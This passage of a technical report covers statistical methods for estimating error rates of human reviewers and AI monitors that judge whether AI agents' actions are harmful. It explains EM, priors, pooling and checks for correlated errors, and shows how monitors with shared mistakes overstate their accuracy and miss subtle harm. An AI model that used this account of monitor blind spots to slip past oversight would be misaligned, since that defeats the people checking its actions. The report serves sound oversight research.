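Planted actions require by far the fewest labels to measure sensitivity. However, mixing 84 of them with 1,000 real actions raises the share of harmful ones from 1% to nearly 9%, which may make the reviewer more watchful than usual. Spreading them over more months would reduce this effect, but the estimate would then average over a period in which the reviewer may change.

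Meir and colleagues combine a small random audit with overlap between labellers. An audit gives an unbiased estimate of each labeller's accuracy, but audits are expensive, and many labellers have few audited items or none. Data on agreement between labellers is plentiful, and a labeller's average agreement with the others rises linearly with accuracy. In the balanced model, this average is (1 + θ × θ̄) / 2, where θ is the labeller's reliability and θ̄ is the average reliability of the others. The audited items can therefore be pooled across labellers and are needed only to estimate the line's slope and intercept.

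Agreement rates can hide differences in accuracy between classes, as the paper shows with two kinds of worker and two equally common labels, A and B. One kind always recognises A and is right about B half the time, and the other kind does the reverse. Every worker is right 75% of the time and agrees with the others 62.5% of the time on average. The paper's method therefore fits a separate line for each label a worker reports, to estimate how often that report is right. For a reviewer, this would give separate estimates of how often a "harmful" mark and a "safe" mark are right, although the audit would again contain few harmful actions.

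A firm can also use planted actions to estimate a reviewer's sensitivity when the mix of blatant and subtle harm changes. For the reviewer who misses most subtle harm, it would need 36 blatant and 84 subtle planted actions to estimate each detection rate with a standard error of 0.05. It could then compute the sensitivity for any mix without retesting the reviewer, provided that the planted subtle actions were as subtle as the real ones.

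## Methods for estimating an overseer's confusion matrix

The standard procedure for turning several raters' marks into confusion matrices is expectation–maximisation (EM), the iterative algorithm from the 1979 paper. EM works well when each rater has judged many actions of every class, which is rare in oversight. Later methods make up for missing marks with other information, such as how raters usually behave or what the actions contain.

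### One round of EM by hand

EM starts with a rough guess at each action's probability of harm. It estimates the raters' error rates from these probabilities by counting, then uses the error rates and the prevalence to update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and repeats the two steps. qᵢ(k) denotes the current probability that action i belongs to class k.

1. Set qᵢ(k) to the share of raters who put action i in class k.
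2. Re-estimate the prevalence and the matrices (the maximisation step). The prevalence π(k) is the average of qᵢ(k) over all actions. The entry θⱼ(k, y) is the sum of qᵢ(k) over the actions that rater j marked y, divided by its sum over all the actions that rater j judged.
3. Recompute the probabilities (the expectation step). For each action, multiply π(k) by θⱼ(k, y) for every rater who judged it, then scale the results to sum to 1 across the classes.
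4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A missing mark needs no special treatment, because the sums and products for that action leave out that rater. The table shows eight actions, three raters and three missing marks.

| Action | Reviewer | Colleague | Monitor | Share of "harmful" votes | Chance of harm after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful | 1 | 0.97 |
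| 2 | harmful | – | harmful | 1 | 0.92 |
| 3 | safe | harmful | harmful | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 4 | safe | harmful | – | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 5 | harmful | safe | safe | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 6 | safe | safe | harmful | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 7 | safe | safe | safe | 0 | 0.02 |
| 8 | safe | – | safe | 0 | 0.06 |

The shares of "harmful" votes add up to 3.83, so the first estimate of prevalence is 3.83 / 8 = 0.48. The reviewer flagged actions 1, 2 and 5, whose shares add up to 2.33, which gives a sensitivity of 2.33 / 3.83 = 0.61. The same three actions carry 0.67 of the 4.17 units of "safe" weight, so the reviewer's false-alarm rate is 0.16. Doing the same for the others gives:

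| Rater | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Colleague | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Monitor | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The expectation step for action 4 then compares two products. If the action is harmful, the reviewer missed it and the colleague caught it, which has probability 0.48 × 0.39 × 0.76 = 0.143. If it is safe, the reviewer was right and the colleague raised a false alarm, which has probability 0.52 × 0.84 × 0.26 = 0.115. The chance of harm is 0.143 / (0.143 + 0.115) = 0.55, so EM breaks a tie that majority voting could not. Actions 5 and 6 both began with one vote in three for harm, but their estimated chances of harm end at 0.13 and 0.31. The monitor seldom misses harm, so its "safe" mark on action 5 is strong evidence that the action is safe.

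In the next round, the reviewer's estimated sensitivity drops to 0.54. If the rounds continue, the reviewer's estimates settle at a sensitivity of 0.48 and a specificity of 0.72, and the colleague's estimated error rates shrink to zero, based on only six marks. When the data are this thin, the likelihood that EM maximises is highest near such extreme values. EM gives only a single best-fitting matrix, with no margin of error to show how unreliable the estimates are.

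### Zeros and dead ends

Once an estimated error rate reaches exactly zero, later iterations cannot change it. Suppose action 5 were missing from the table. The monitor would then have marked "safe" only actions 7 and 8, which start with no "harmful" weight, so its estimated miss rate would be zero. The expectation step would then give every action the monitor marked safe a zero chance of harm, whatever the other raters said, and the next maximisation step would again estimate a miss rate of zero.

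The firm is most likely to fall into this trap when it initialises EM with one rater's labels. If EM starts by treating the reviewer's marks as the truth for all eight actions, it estimates that the reviewer never errs and the colleague guesses, then stops immediately. The solution in which the colleague never errs makes the observed marks about four times as probable, but EM can't reach it from this start. Likewise, if a firm initialises EM with a trusted AI model's labels and treats them as certain, EM will estimate that the model never errs.

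EM can also stop at the wrong solution without any zeros. No round lowers the likelihood of the marks, but the likelihood can have several peaks, and the starting point determines which one EM climbs. If every starting matrix has two identical rows, each action's probability of harm equals the prevalence, so every round produces identical rows again. The usual precaution is to run EM from several starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

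### A start with a guarantee

EM had a good practical record for 35 years without a proof that it would find the right answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, supplied one by computing the starting point from the data instead of from votes:

1. Divide the raters into three groups and average each group's marks on every action, which turns the groups into three composite raters.
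2. Apply a many-class version of the earlier three-rater calculation, which uses pairwise and three-way averages, to recover each group's average matrix and the prevalence.
3. Compare each rater's marks with another group's average marks to recover that rater's own matrix.
4. Run EM from these matrices for at least one round.

The method is called spectral because step 2 breaks the averages into components, much as a prism splits light into a spectrum. The raters in each group must, on average, give the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one, though individual raters can do worse.

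Under these and some further conditions, Zhang and colleagues proved that a single round of EM is enough to get every label right with high probability. The squared error in row k of rater j's matrix is then at most

48 ln(2JK / δ) / nⱼₖ

where J is the number of raters, K the number of classes, δ the accepted chance of failure and nⱼₖ the number of class-k actions that rater j can expect to judge. They also proved that no method can make the error shrink faster than 1 / nⱼₖ. The denominator is why rare harm limits any estimate of a reviewer's sensitivity, however many safe actions the reviewer also judges.

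The constants in the formula are too loose for planning. With ten raters, two classes and a 5% chance of failure, the formula guarantees each sensitivity to within 0.05 only with about 64,000 harmful actions per rater. The first stage also requires a number of items proportional to 1 / σ¹³, where σ measures how well the groups distinguish the classes, so halving σ multiplies the requirement by 8,192. The number of raters must also grow with the logarithm of the number of items, which is practical for a crowd but not for a team of three.

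Starting EM from a spectral estimate instead of majority votes made little difference to the final labels. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 raters and 1,000 two-class items, with each rater labelling a fifth of the items. EM mislabelled 7.64% of items from the spectral start and 7.65% from majority votes, while majority voting alone mislabelled 18.85%. On five real datasets, the error rates from the two starts differed by at most about one percentage point, or one bird photograph out of 108. In the simulation, the only test where the true confusion matrices were known, EM reached good estimates of them in fewer rounds from the spectral start. MultiSPA, which needs only pairs of raters, can also provide a starting point.

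Their version raises any entry of the starting matrices below 0.000001 to that value, which avoids the zero trap but still lets one mark shift the odds by a factor of up to a million. It also leaves the prevalence out of the expectation step, which amounts to assuming that all classes are equally common. In the running example, where 10% of actions are harmful, an action that the reviewer flags and the colleague passes has a 23% chance of being harmful, but under the equal-classes assumption the estimate is 73%.

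### Adding imaginary labels

Bayesian estimation, which combines the marks with a prior, also helps when data are sparse. The usual prior for one row of a matrix is a Dirichlet distribution, which acts like a set of imaginary marks added to the rater's real ones. The updated estimate for each entry is its number of imaginary and real marks divided by the total number of both in the row.

Suppose a reviewer has judged only five actions that turned out to be harmful, flagging two and passing three. Counting alone gives a sensitivity of 0.40. The table shows how three different priors change this estimate.

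| Imaginary marks (harmful, safe) | Sensitivity before any data | Sensitivity after 2 flags in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 3 / 7 = 0.43 |
| 4, 1 | 0.80 | 6 / 10 = 0.60 |
| 11, 1 | 0.92 | 13 / 17 = 0.76 |

With the middle prior there are five imaginary marks and five real ones, so the estimate is 0.60, halfway between 0.80 and 0.40. Its 95% interval is wide, from 0.30 to 0.86, because five actions reveal little. When nobody knows the true labels, the method adds the probabilities from the expectation step instead of whole marks. In the eight-action example, the colleague would end up flagging all three harmful actions. The middle prior would put that sensitivity at 7/8 instead of 1, which would remove the zero trap.

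The middle and last rows follow the priors in *TrueLabel + Confusions* (Liu and Wang, 2012). Liu and Wang worked on a search engine whose trained judges rated web pages for relevance to a query. Each page normally got one rating, but the company secretly mixed in a small set that every judge rated, to see what each judge tended to confuse. This is similar to a firm planting actions in a reviewer's queue.

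Liu and Wang compared three models: Dawid–Skene, one matrix shared by all judges, and a separate matrix for each judge with the imaginary marks above as a prior. In a simulation with three judges and three classes, Dawid–Skene recovered labels and matrices best with 2,000 items or more. With fewer items it got worse quickly, while the model with a prior kept label accuracy above 0.9 even with five items. The single shared matrix did badly throughout because the judges differed.

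The five-item result is less impressive than it looks, because a method that ignored the data and returned the prior would have scored well. The simulated judges' accuracy averaged 70% across the classes, and the prior assumed 67%. The rarest class made up 5% of items, so a sample of five would usually contain no example of it.

Their real data are better evidence that fitting a separate full matrix for each judge overfits small samples. With 148 judges and five relevance grades, Dawid–Skene has up to 2,964 parameters, but the sparsest test had only 160 training ratings, five for each of 32 pages. As ratings became scarce, Dawid–Skene's accuracy on the labels fell more than any other method's, and its matrices varied erratically from judge to judge. Matrices from the model with a prior also improved predictions on new pages, which is indirect evidence that they captured the judges' real error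 patterns, since the true matrices were unknown. When the firm had no earlier data on its judges, majority voting came close to the best method, probably because the judges were well trained and knew the firm was watching.

A prior that suits trained judges may not suit overseers. Anthropic's paid testers stopped about 14% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. After five such commands, the middle prior would on average give an estimated stop rate of 47% for one of these testers, more than three times the true rate. The prior matters less as data accumulates, but harmful actions are rare in oversight data.

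### Learning from the other reviewers

A firm can estimate the imaginary marks from its other reviewers instead of choosing them. Each reviewer's matrix then moves towards the group's average by an amount that depends on how much the reviewers differ and how many marks each one has. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

Suppose a firm's reviewers have an average sensitivity of 0.60 and typically fall within about 0.11 of it. Using the group to help estimate one reviewer's sensitivity is then like adding about 20 imaginary harmful actions to that reviewer's record, 12 of them flagged. A new reviewer who flagged two of five harmful actions would get an estimate of 14 / 25 = 0.56. An experienced reviewer who flagged 80 of 200 would get 92 / 220 = 0.42, close to the raw rate of 0.40. If the reviewers differed twice as much, the group would add only about four imaginary actions, and the new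 reviewer's estimate would be 0.49.

Paun and colleagues compared partial pooling with five other models on four sets of human labels. They hid some labels and scored each model by the probability it gave them, with higher scores being better. On a set of 177 items labelled by 34 people, Dawid–Skene scored −1.19 per item, its partially pooled version scored −0.63, and a single matrix shared by everyone scored −0.75. All 34 annotators were more than 95% accurate, so their separate matrices mostly reflected noise.

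Partial pooling did worse than plain Dawid–Skene in Phrase Detectives, the online game, labelling 89% of items correctly compared with 94%. A handful of excellent players supplied most of the labels, and many more weaker players supplied the rest. The partially pooled model assumes that players' abilities follow a single bell curve, so it pulled its estimates for the good players towards those for the weak majority. Its accuracy estimates for the good players correlated at 0.91 with their real accuracy, compared with 0.99 for Dawid–Skene. An AI firm might have the same mixture if it combined labels from a few trained safety reviewers with those from thousands of developers approving commands. Giving each group its own average avoids the problem, and sorting overseers into profiles is a more elaborate version of the same idea.

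### Using what the actions contain

The methods so far use only the marks an action received and ignore its content, such as the command, the files it touched and the task the engineer had set. In their radiology work, Raykar and colleagues used content by replacing the single prevalence π(k) in the expectation step with a logistic regression, which predicts each item's probability of being cancerous from measurements of the image. The maximisation step re-estimates the raters' sensitivities and specificities and retrains the regression on the updated probabilities.

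This changes action 4 in the table substantially. Together, the reviewer's and colleague's marks multiply the odds of harm by 1.35. If the classifier gives the action a 10% chance of harm because it looks like routine file cleaning, the combined chance is 13%. If the command sends data to an outside address and the classifier gives 80%, the combined chance is 84%.

In principle, the method can estimate a lone reviewer's error rates. Among actions the classifier scores as almost certainly harmful, the share the reviewer flags should level off at the reviewer's sensitivity, and among those it scores as almost certainly safe, the share should level off at the false-alarm rate. But this assumes the reviewer is equally likely to catch any harmful action. If the reviewer catches blatant harm easily but subtle harm rarely, the method would greatly overestimate their sensitivity, because the classifier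 gives its highest scores to the blatant cases. The classifier also trains on the reviewer's labels, so it can reproduce the reviewer's mistakes.

Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, avoid estimating matrices altogether. They take any trained classifier and average its probabilities with the raters' votes. All raters share one assumed accuracy, and each has a weight that depends on how often they agree with other raters:

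weight = 1 − (1 − agreement with other raters) / (1 − accuracy of always giving the commonest label)

The classifier gets a similar weight, multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item. These few quantities are much easier to estimate than a full matrix, but the weighting works poorly for oversight. The firm's reviewer and colleague agree on 83% of actions. If ties count as "safe", as they do in CROWDLAB's experiments, always answering "safe" matches the pair's consensus 94.75% of the time. The reviewer's weight is then 1 − 0.17 / 0.0525 = −2.24. A program would have to replace this negative weight with zero, and so ignore a reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions.

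Goh and colleagues at the data-quality company Cleanlab tested the method on photographs of ten kinds of object. To make the task realistic, they kept the worst annotators and added better ones only until each of the 10,000 photographs had at least one label. They report that majority voting mislabeled 398 photographs. They then took the 500 labels that each method rated least reliable and counted the errors among them.

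| Method, with the stronger of two classifiers | Errors among the 500 least trusted labels |
|---|---|
| CROWDLAB | 275 |
| Classifier alone | 255 |
| Dawid–Skene matrices, with the classifier's probabilities as the prior | 234 |
| Dawid–Skene | 172 |
| Dawid–Skene, with the classifier as an extra rater | 159 |

Most of the gain over Dawid–Skene came from the classifier, which on its own did nearly as well as CROWDLAB and was slightly better among the 100 least trusted labels. The comparison covered labels and the ranking of raters by overall accuracy, but not confusion matrices, which CROWDLAB doesn't produce. It is therefore little help in correcting for a reviewer who misses harm but seldom raises false alarms.

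*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) returns to the examiners' models of ability and difficulty. Like EM, its procedure starts from majority votes and alternates between estimating the labels and estimating everything else. One version adds a confusion matrix by letting each rater's ability vary by class and learning which wrong answers the rater tends to give. It also places partial-pooling priors on abilities and difficulties to handle having several parameters for every item.

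Wullschleger and colleagues tested whether the procedure recovers abilities without the true labels by fitting the same models again with those labels and comparing the estimates. Ability estimates matched closely on five of six datasets. Difficulty estimates matched less consistently, and estimates of a parameter for lucky guesses matched worst. They measured agreement by correlation, which would not detect a method that overestimated every rater's ability by the same amount.

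They use the items' content only afterwards, when they train a classifier on the raters' individual labels and correct for errors in those labels with the model of the raters. No method they tried, including established ones, significantly improved on a classifier trained on majority votes in both accuracy and calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies).

### Comparing the methods on labels

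The table gives the share of correct labels, or for Wullschleger and colleagues the closely related F1 score as a percentage.

| Study and raters | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paun and colleagues, 164 online workers judging text | 10 | 90 | 92 | 93 (partial pooling) |
| Paun and colleagues, 294 game players | about 7 | 88 | 94 | 89 (partial pooling) |
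| Wullschleger and colleagues, 20 people naming similar-looking animals | about 5 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 84.6 (item response with a matrix) |
| Wullschleger and colleagues, 747 people labelling small photographs | 3 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 (item response with a matrix) |

Full confusion matrices helped most with the look-alike animals, which people tend to confuse in the same ways. With three labels per photograph, 747 raters and ten classes, plain Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than majority voting. Wullschleger and colleagues also replaced some raters' labels on the animal photographs with random ones. Dawid–Skene did best when few raters were affected, but the item response models overtook it as the number grew.

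A simulation by Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, is the most favourable to Dawid–Skene. The project sorts product names from shop receipts for inflation statistics. Of its 12 simulated annotators, five were right 85% to 97% of the time, five 58% to 72%, and two 35% to 50%. With three votes on each of 1,500 items, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.2% of the labels and majority voting 81.2%. When the annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, which resembles an overseer's errors, the figures were 88.1% and 79.4%. Classifiers trained on the recovered labels also improved, with the best model's F1 rising from 0.956 to 0.973.

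These conditions are far better than a firm can expect. The simulated annotators were designed to err independently, half the items belonged to each class, and each annotator judged about 375 items. Beskorovainyi reported how many labels each method recovered but not how close the estimated matrices were to the true ones, though the simulation would have allowed that comparison.

The same study tested a simpler rule, taken from a working system, that raises an annotator's weight by 0.1 after each agreement with the group's verdict and lowers it by 0.1 after each disagreement, with a maximum of 2. With three votes per item, the rule was exactly as accurate as majority voting. Good and mediocre annotators both reached the maximum, and even those who were usually wrong ended near 1.9, because each annotator's own vote made up a third of the verdict used to score them. A firm that scores reviewers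 against a consensus should exclude each reviewer's own vote from that consensus.

Of these studies, only the simulations by Zhang and colleagues and by Liu and Wang compared estimated confusion matrices with the true ones. The evidence for choosing between methods is therefore mostly about how accurately they infer labels.

### Choosing a method

For a single overseer, the simplest method is best. The firm should plant actions whose true labels it knows, count the overseer's correct and incorrect labels, and add a weak Dirichlet prior, because EM can't separate one person's errors from the prevalence of harmful actions. If the overseer catches 59 of 84 planted harmful actions, a prior worth four imaginary catches and one imaginary miss moves the estimated catch rate only from 0.70 to 0.71. With five planted harmful actions, that prior counts as much as the data, so the firm should report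 the credible interval and try a second prior to see whether the monitor's decisions change.

A team of three to ten reviewers with some overlapping work can use the Dawid–Skene model, with a prior on every matrix. Partial pooling is attractive here, but three reviewers provide very little information about how much reviewers in general differ, so the firm will have to supply most of it. The firm should fit the model with a Bayesian method that gives a range for every matrix entry. Paun and colleagues ran each model from four scattered starting points to check that the runs agreed, and used about five gold items per class to identify which class was which. That many gold items could be enough for a firm to identify its classes, but not to measure a reviewer's errors.

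A firm with hundreds of raters has more options. If each rater has judged many items of every class, plain Dawid–Skene is a sound choice, provided it starts from majority votes and is smoothed so that no estimated probability is zero. If most raters have judged only a few items, partial pooling within groups of similar raters should do better. CROWDLAB is worth considering when most items have a single label, the classes are reasonably balanced and the firm wants clean labels more than a description of its raters. But large pools seldom oversee individual AI actions, and developers who approve commands in their own sessions rarely judge the same commands as each other. The firm can still count these developers' responses to planted actions and pool the counts across them.

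## What goes wrong when raters make the same mistakes

Premise 4 is that raters' errors are independent given the correct label, or that a model can capture the dependence between them. A firm with one human overseer will usually use AI models as its second and third raters, because they can mark every action cheaply. If those models tend to make the same mistakes, the estimated error rates can be badly wrong and still fit the marks perfectly.

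### Two AIs that agree too often

Suppose a human and two AIs label items as harmful or harmless. Half the items are harmful, and each rater is right on 80% of all items. The human's mistakes are unrelated to the AIs', so the human agrees with each AI on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. The AIs agree with each other on 90%, because they are both right on 75% of items and both wrong on 15%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would also agree on 68%.

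Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.36 for the human with either AI and 0.80 for the two AIs. The three-rater formula then gives:

- each AI: θ² = 0.36 × 0.80 / 0.36 = 0.80, so θ = 0.89 and the accuracy is 94.7%
- the human: θ² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.80 = 0.16, so θ = 0.40 and the accuracy is 70.1%

The three raters are equally accurate, but the formula puts the AIs 25 points above the human. It assumes that raters agree only because each tracks the truth, so it counts the AIs' extra agreement as skill. The same agreement rates would arise if the AIs had a shared opinion that was right 83.5% of the time, and each AI reported that opinion 94.7% of the time. The human would then match the shared opinion 70.1% of the time. The formula therefore measures all three raters against the AIs' shared opinion instead of the truth.

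Shared mistakes matter most when the human disagrees with both AIs, which happens on 27% of items. The AIs are right in only 56% of these cases. A monitor that relied on the estimated accuracies would put the AIs' chance of being right at 99.3% and would overrule the human every time, even when the human had caught a mistake that both AIs made.

Labeling more items would not help, because the agreement rates would stay the same. Nor would a test of fit, because with three raters, estimating the parameters uses all the observed frequencies and leaves none for the test. Better AIs might not agree with each other any less often. If the two AIs always agreed, the formula would estimate their accuracy at 100% and the human's at 68%.

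### Hard cases make everyone err together

Raters can have dependent errors without sharing any training or habits. Suppose half of harmful acts are blatant and half are subtle, and two overseers each catch 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 60% overall. Within each kind, their mistakes are independent. The share of harmful acts that both catch is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 45%, but it would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% if their mistakes were independent across all harmful acts. An act that one overseer has caught is more likely to be blatant, so the other's chance of catching it rises from 60% to 75%.

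Now suppose there is a third overseer with the same abilities, 10% of actions are harmful, and each overseer flags 5% of safe actions. Working backwards from all three overseers' marks, as before, gives these estimates.

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that are harmful | 10% | 6.1% |
| Each overseer's sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Each overseer's specificity | 0.95 | 0.94 |

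The overseers agree mostly on the blatant acts, so the calculation treats most of the subtle ones as safe. The firm would think its overseers miss 15% of harmful acts when they miss 40%, even though the estimates again fit the marks exactly. Three careful people who have never met can miss the same subtle acts, so replacing the AIs with humans doesn't guarantee independence.

### How alike AI models' mistakes are

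Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' agreement exceeds what their accuracies would produce by chance. Their measure, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), is

κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is the chance that they would give the same answer if they were independent and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the two models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The two AIs in the example score (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. A firm can compute the observed agreement from the models' outputs, but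 it needs the correct answers to compute the expected agreement.

Goel and colleagues studied the answers that 130 models from a public leaderboard gave to two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. On both sets, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't explain much of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind a firm would use as a monitor.

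Nine AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a rival's more capable model 67%. A human rater scored against a trusted AI would likewise get a lower score if their mistakes differed from the AI's.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger collection. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong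 option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Part of this similarity may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, otherwise unrelated models will choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using the remaining models' answers to estimate how often any pair should share a wrong answer. The correction helps identify unusually similar pairs, but it doesn't make the Dawid–Skene model valid, because that model assumes independent errors and shared mistakes violate the assumption whatever their cause.

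The clearest disagreement is over how to measure similarity. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested five measures on 31,900 small groups drawn from 30 models and found that they mostly reflected the models' accuracy. After controlling for accuracy, there was only a modest tendency for groups with more shared errors to gain less from voting. This weakens claims based on raw overlap in mistakes, but it applies less to CAPA, which already adjusts for accuracy. The paper also found that voting beat the best member in only about 10% of groups of three, which agrees with the other studies' practical result.

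### What a panel of AIs is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the dependence as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0), and as one vote if their errors are perfectly correlated (φ = 1). The two AIs in the example have an error correlation of 0.69, so together they count as about 1.2 independent votes.

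Nine models from seven companies labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. With independent errors, the expected number would be less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, instead of the roughly 0.02% expected with independent errors.

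Kohli also ran the Dawid–Skene model on these marks. It labelled 70.7% of the items correctly, compared with 72.0% for majority voting. On three other sets, it was 0.8 points more accurate than majority voting, 0.1 points less accurate and equally accurate. These differences in label accuracy are small. The example above suggests that the estimated confusion matrices would have larger errors, but Kohli didn't compare them with the true ones.

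Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 models from ten companies, including several released in 2026. By the same formula, the 32 judges were worth 2.0, 2.2 and 2.0 votes on three tasks. This implies error correlations between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's panel on the same tasks. The higher correlations are consistent with the trend towards more similar mistakes, though the larger panel also included more models from the same company. On a separate test of toxic comments, 32 judges were worth 1.7 votes.

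The number depends on what the judges are used for. Li and colleagues also estimated that between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people would reproduce the spread of human opinion on each item as accurately as the panel did. They projected that adding more judges like these would raise that number only to between 2.4 and 4.0. When they measured how varied the judges' departures from human opinion were, they got 4.2 to 6.5. For estimating error rates against a single right answer, the figure of about two is the relevant one.

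Ambiguity doesn't explain most of the effect, even though many of these items have no clear answer and a shared "error" on them might be a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. Kohli's panel was worth 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a test with definite right answers. Sorting items by how much people disagreed accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The items that are hard for AIs may not be the ones that divide people.

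For comparison, Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 collected for each item. These panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The simulated people erred independently on any given item, so the panels fell short of ten votes only because some items were harder than others. None of these studies had models judge the actions of an AI agent, so a firm would have to measure the correlation for its own task.

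### Putting the dependence into the model

Medical statisticians have worked on dependent errors for decades, because two tests that detect the same antibody tend to miss the same patients. One type of latent class model adds a term for each dependent pair:

P(both flag | harmful) = s₁s₂ + c

Here s₁ and s₂ are the raters' sensitivities, and c is 0 if they err independently. For the two overseers above, c is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. Another type of model gives each item a hidden score, such as how subtle a harmful act is, that raises or lowers each rater's chance of flagging it. This suits raters who struggle with the same cases. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) adds a hidden layer between the truth and the raters, so each group of similar raters can have a shared opinion, like the one the two AIs report in the example.

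Estimating the added terms takes more data. *Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) counts the unknowns when raters can depend on each other in any way. With n raters and two classes, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 unknowns and only 2ⁿ − 1 observed frequencies. Three raters leave 15 unknowns for 7 frequencies, four leave 31 for 15, and the gap keeps growing with more raters. The firm must therefore assume that most of the raters are independent and specify which ones are not.

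Dependent raters can be merged into one, and *Domain Latent Class Models* (Bowers and Culpepper, 2023) gives an algorithm that does this automatically. For example, two AIs that each answer "safe" or "harmful" become one rater with four possible answers. Kruskal's condition requires three sources, and the merged AIs count as only one. One human and two dependent AIs therefore supply only two sources, as do one human and twenty AIs that all depend on one another. The firm would need a second human whose errors are independent of the first's, or some other outside source of information about the truth.

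Even with four raters, the marks may not show which raters share mistakes. Suppose we add a second human to the example who is also right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of everyone else's. Two different explanations of who shares mistakes then produce exactly the same frequencies for all 16 patterns of marks.

| | Accuracy of each AI | Accuracy of each human | Who shares mistakes |
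|---|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | 80% | 80% | The AIs |
| Alternative | 94.7% | 70.1% | The humans |

The firm cannot distinguish between them by collecting more marks, so it has to use what it knows about its raters to decide which pair is more likely to be dependent.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, found that the usual statistical checks often flag the wrong tests as dependent. They simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which made dependent errors on diseased patients. Three standard checks flagged the dependent pair 10% to 12% of the time and the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time. Checks of overall fit missed the dependence in a quarter to a third of cases. Assuming independence typically overstated the dependent tests' sensitivities by about 9 percentage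 points, and in some settings by as much as 40.

The models do better when researchers know in advance which raters' errors are dependent. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated data based on tests for HIV, tuberculosis and other diseases. Models with the correct dependent pairs improved substantially on the independence model, though their performance varied. Including every possible pair, with priors that shrink unnecessary terms towards zero, gave reasonable results for simple dependence but unreliable ones for complex patterns. A firm has good grounds for assuming that its AIs' errors are dependent, but less reason to assume that its human errs independently of them, since Anthropic's testers seemed to miss some of the same planted commands as the classifier.

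### Alarms that need no right answers

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) looks for patterns in raters' marks that no set of right answers could explain. It uses only the counts of each rater's answers, so it doesn't need to assume that raters err independently.

Suppose a firm requires every rater to catch at least 90% of harmful actions and to pass at least 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 actions, the reviewer flags 105 and the AI monitor flags 225. If the reviewer meets the standard, at most 116 actions are harmful, because 90% of any larger number would exceed 105. If the monitor meets it, at least 139 are harmful, because it can wrongly flag at most a tenth of the safe ones. These can't both be true, so at least one rater fails the standard.

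The alarm has no false positives, provided that each action has a right answer. In a demonstration with 25 comparisons of chatbot replies, a computer search showed that GPT-4 and a group of human graders could not both be more than 50% accurate on every type of answer. But the alarm doesn't identify which rater failed. It also can't detect when two raters agree on a wrong answer, as *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) states. Shared mistakes increase agreement, which makes the alarm less likely to sound.

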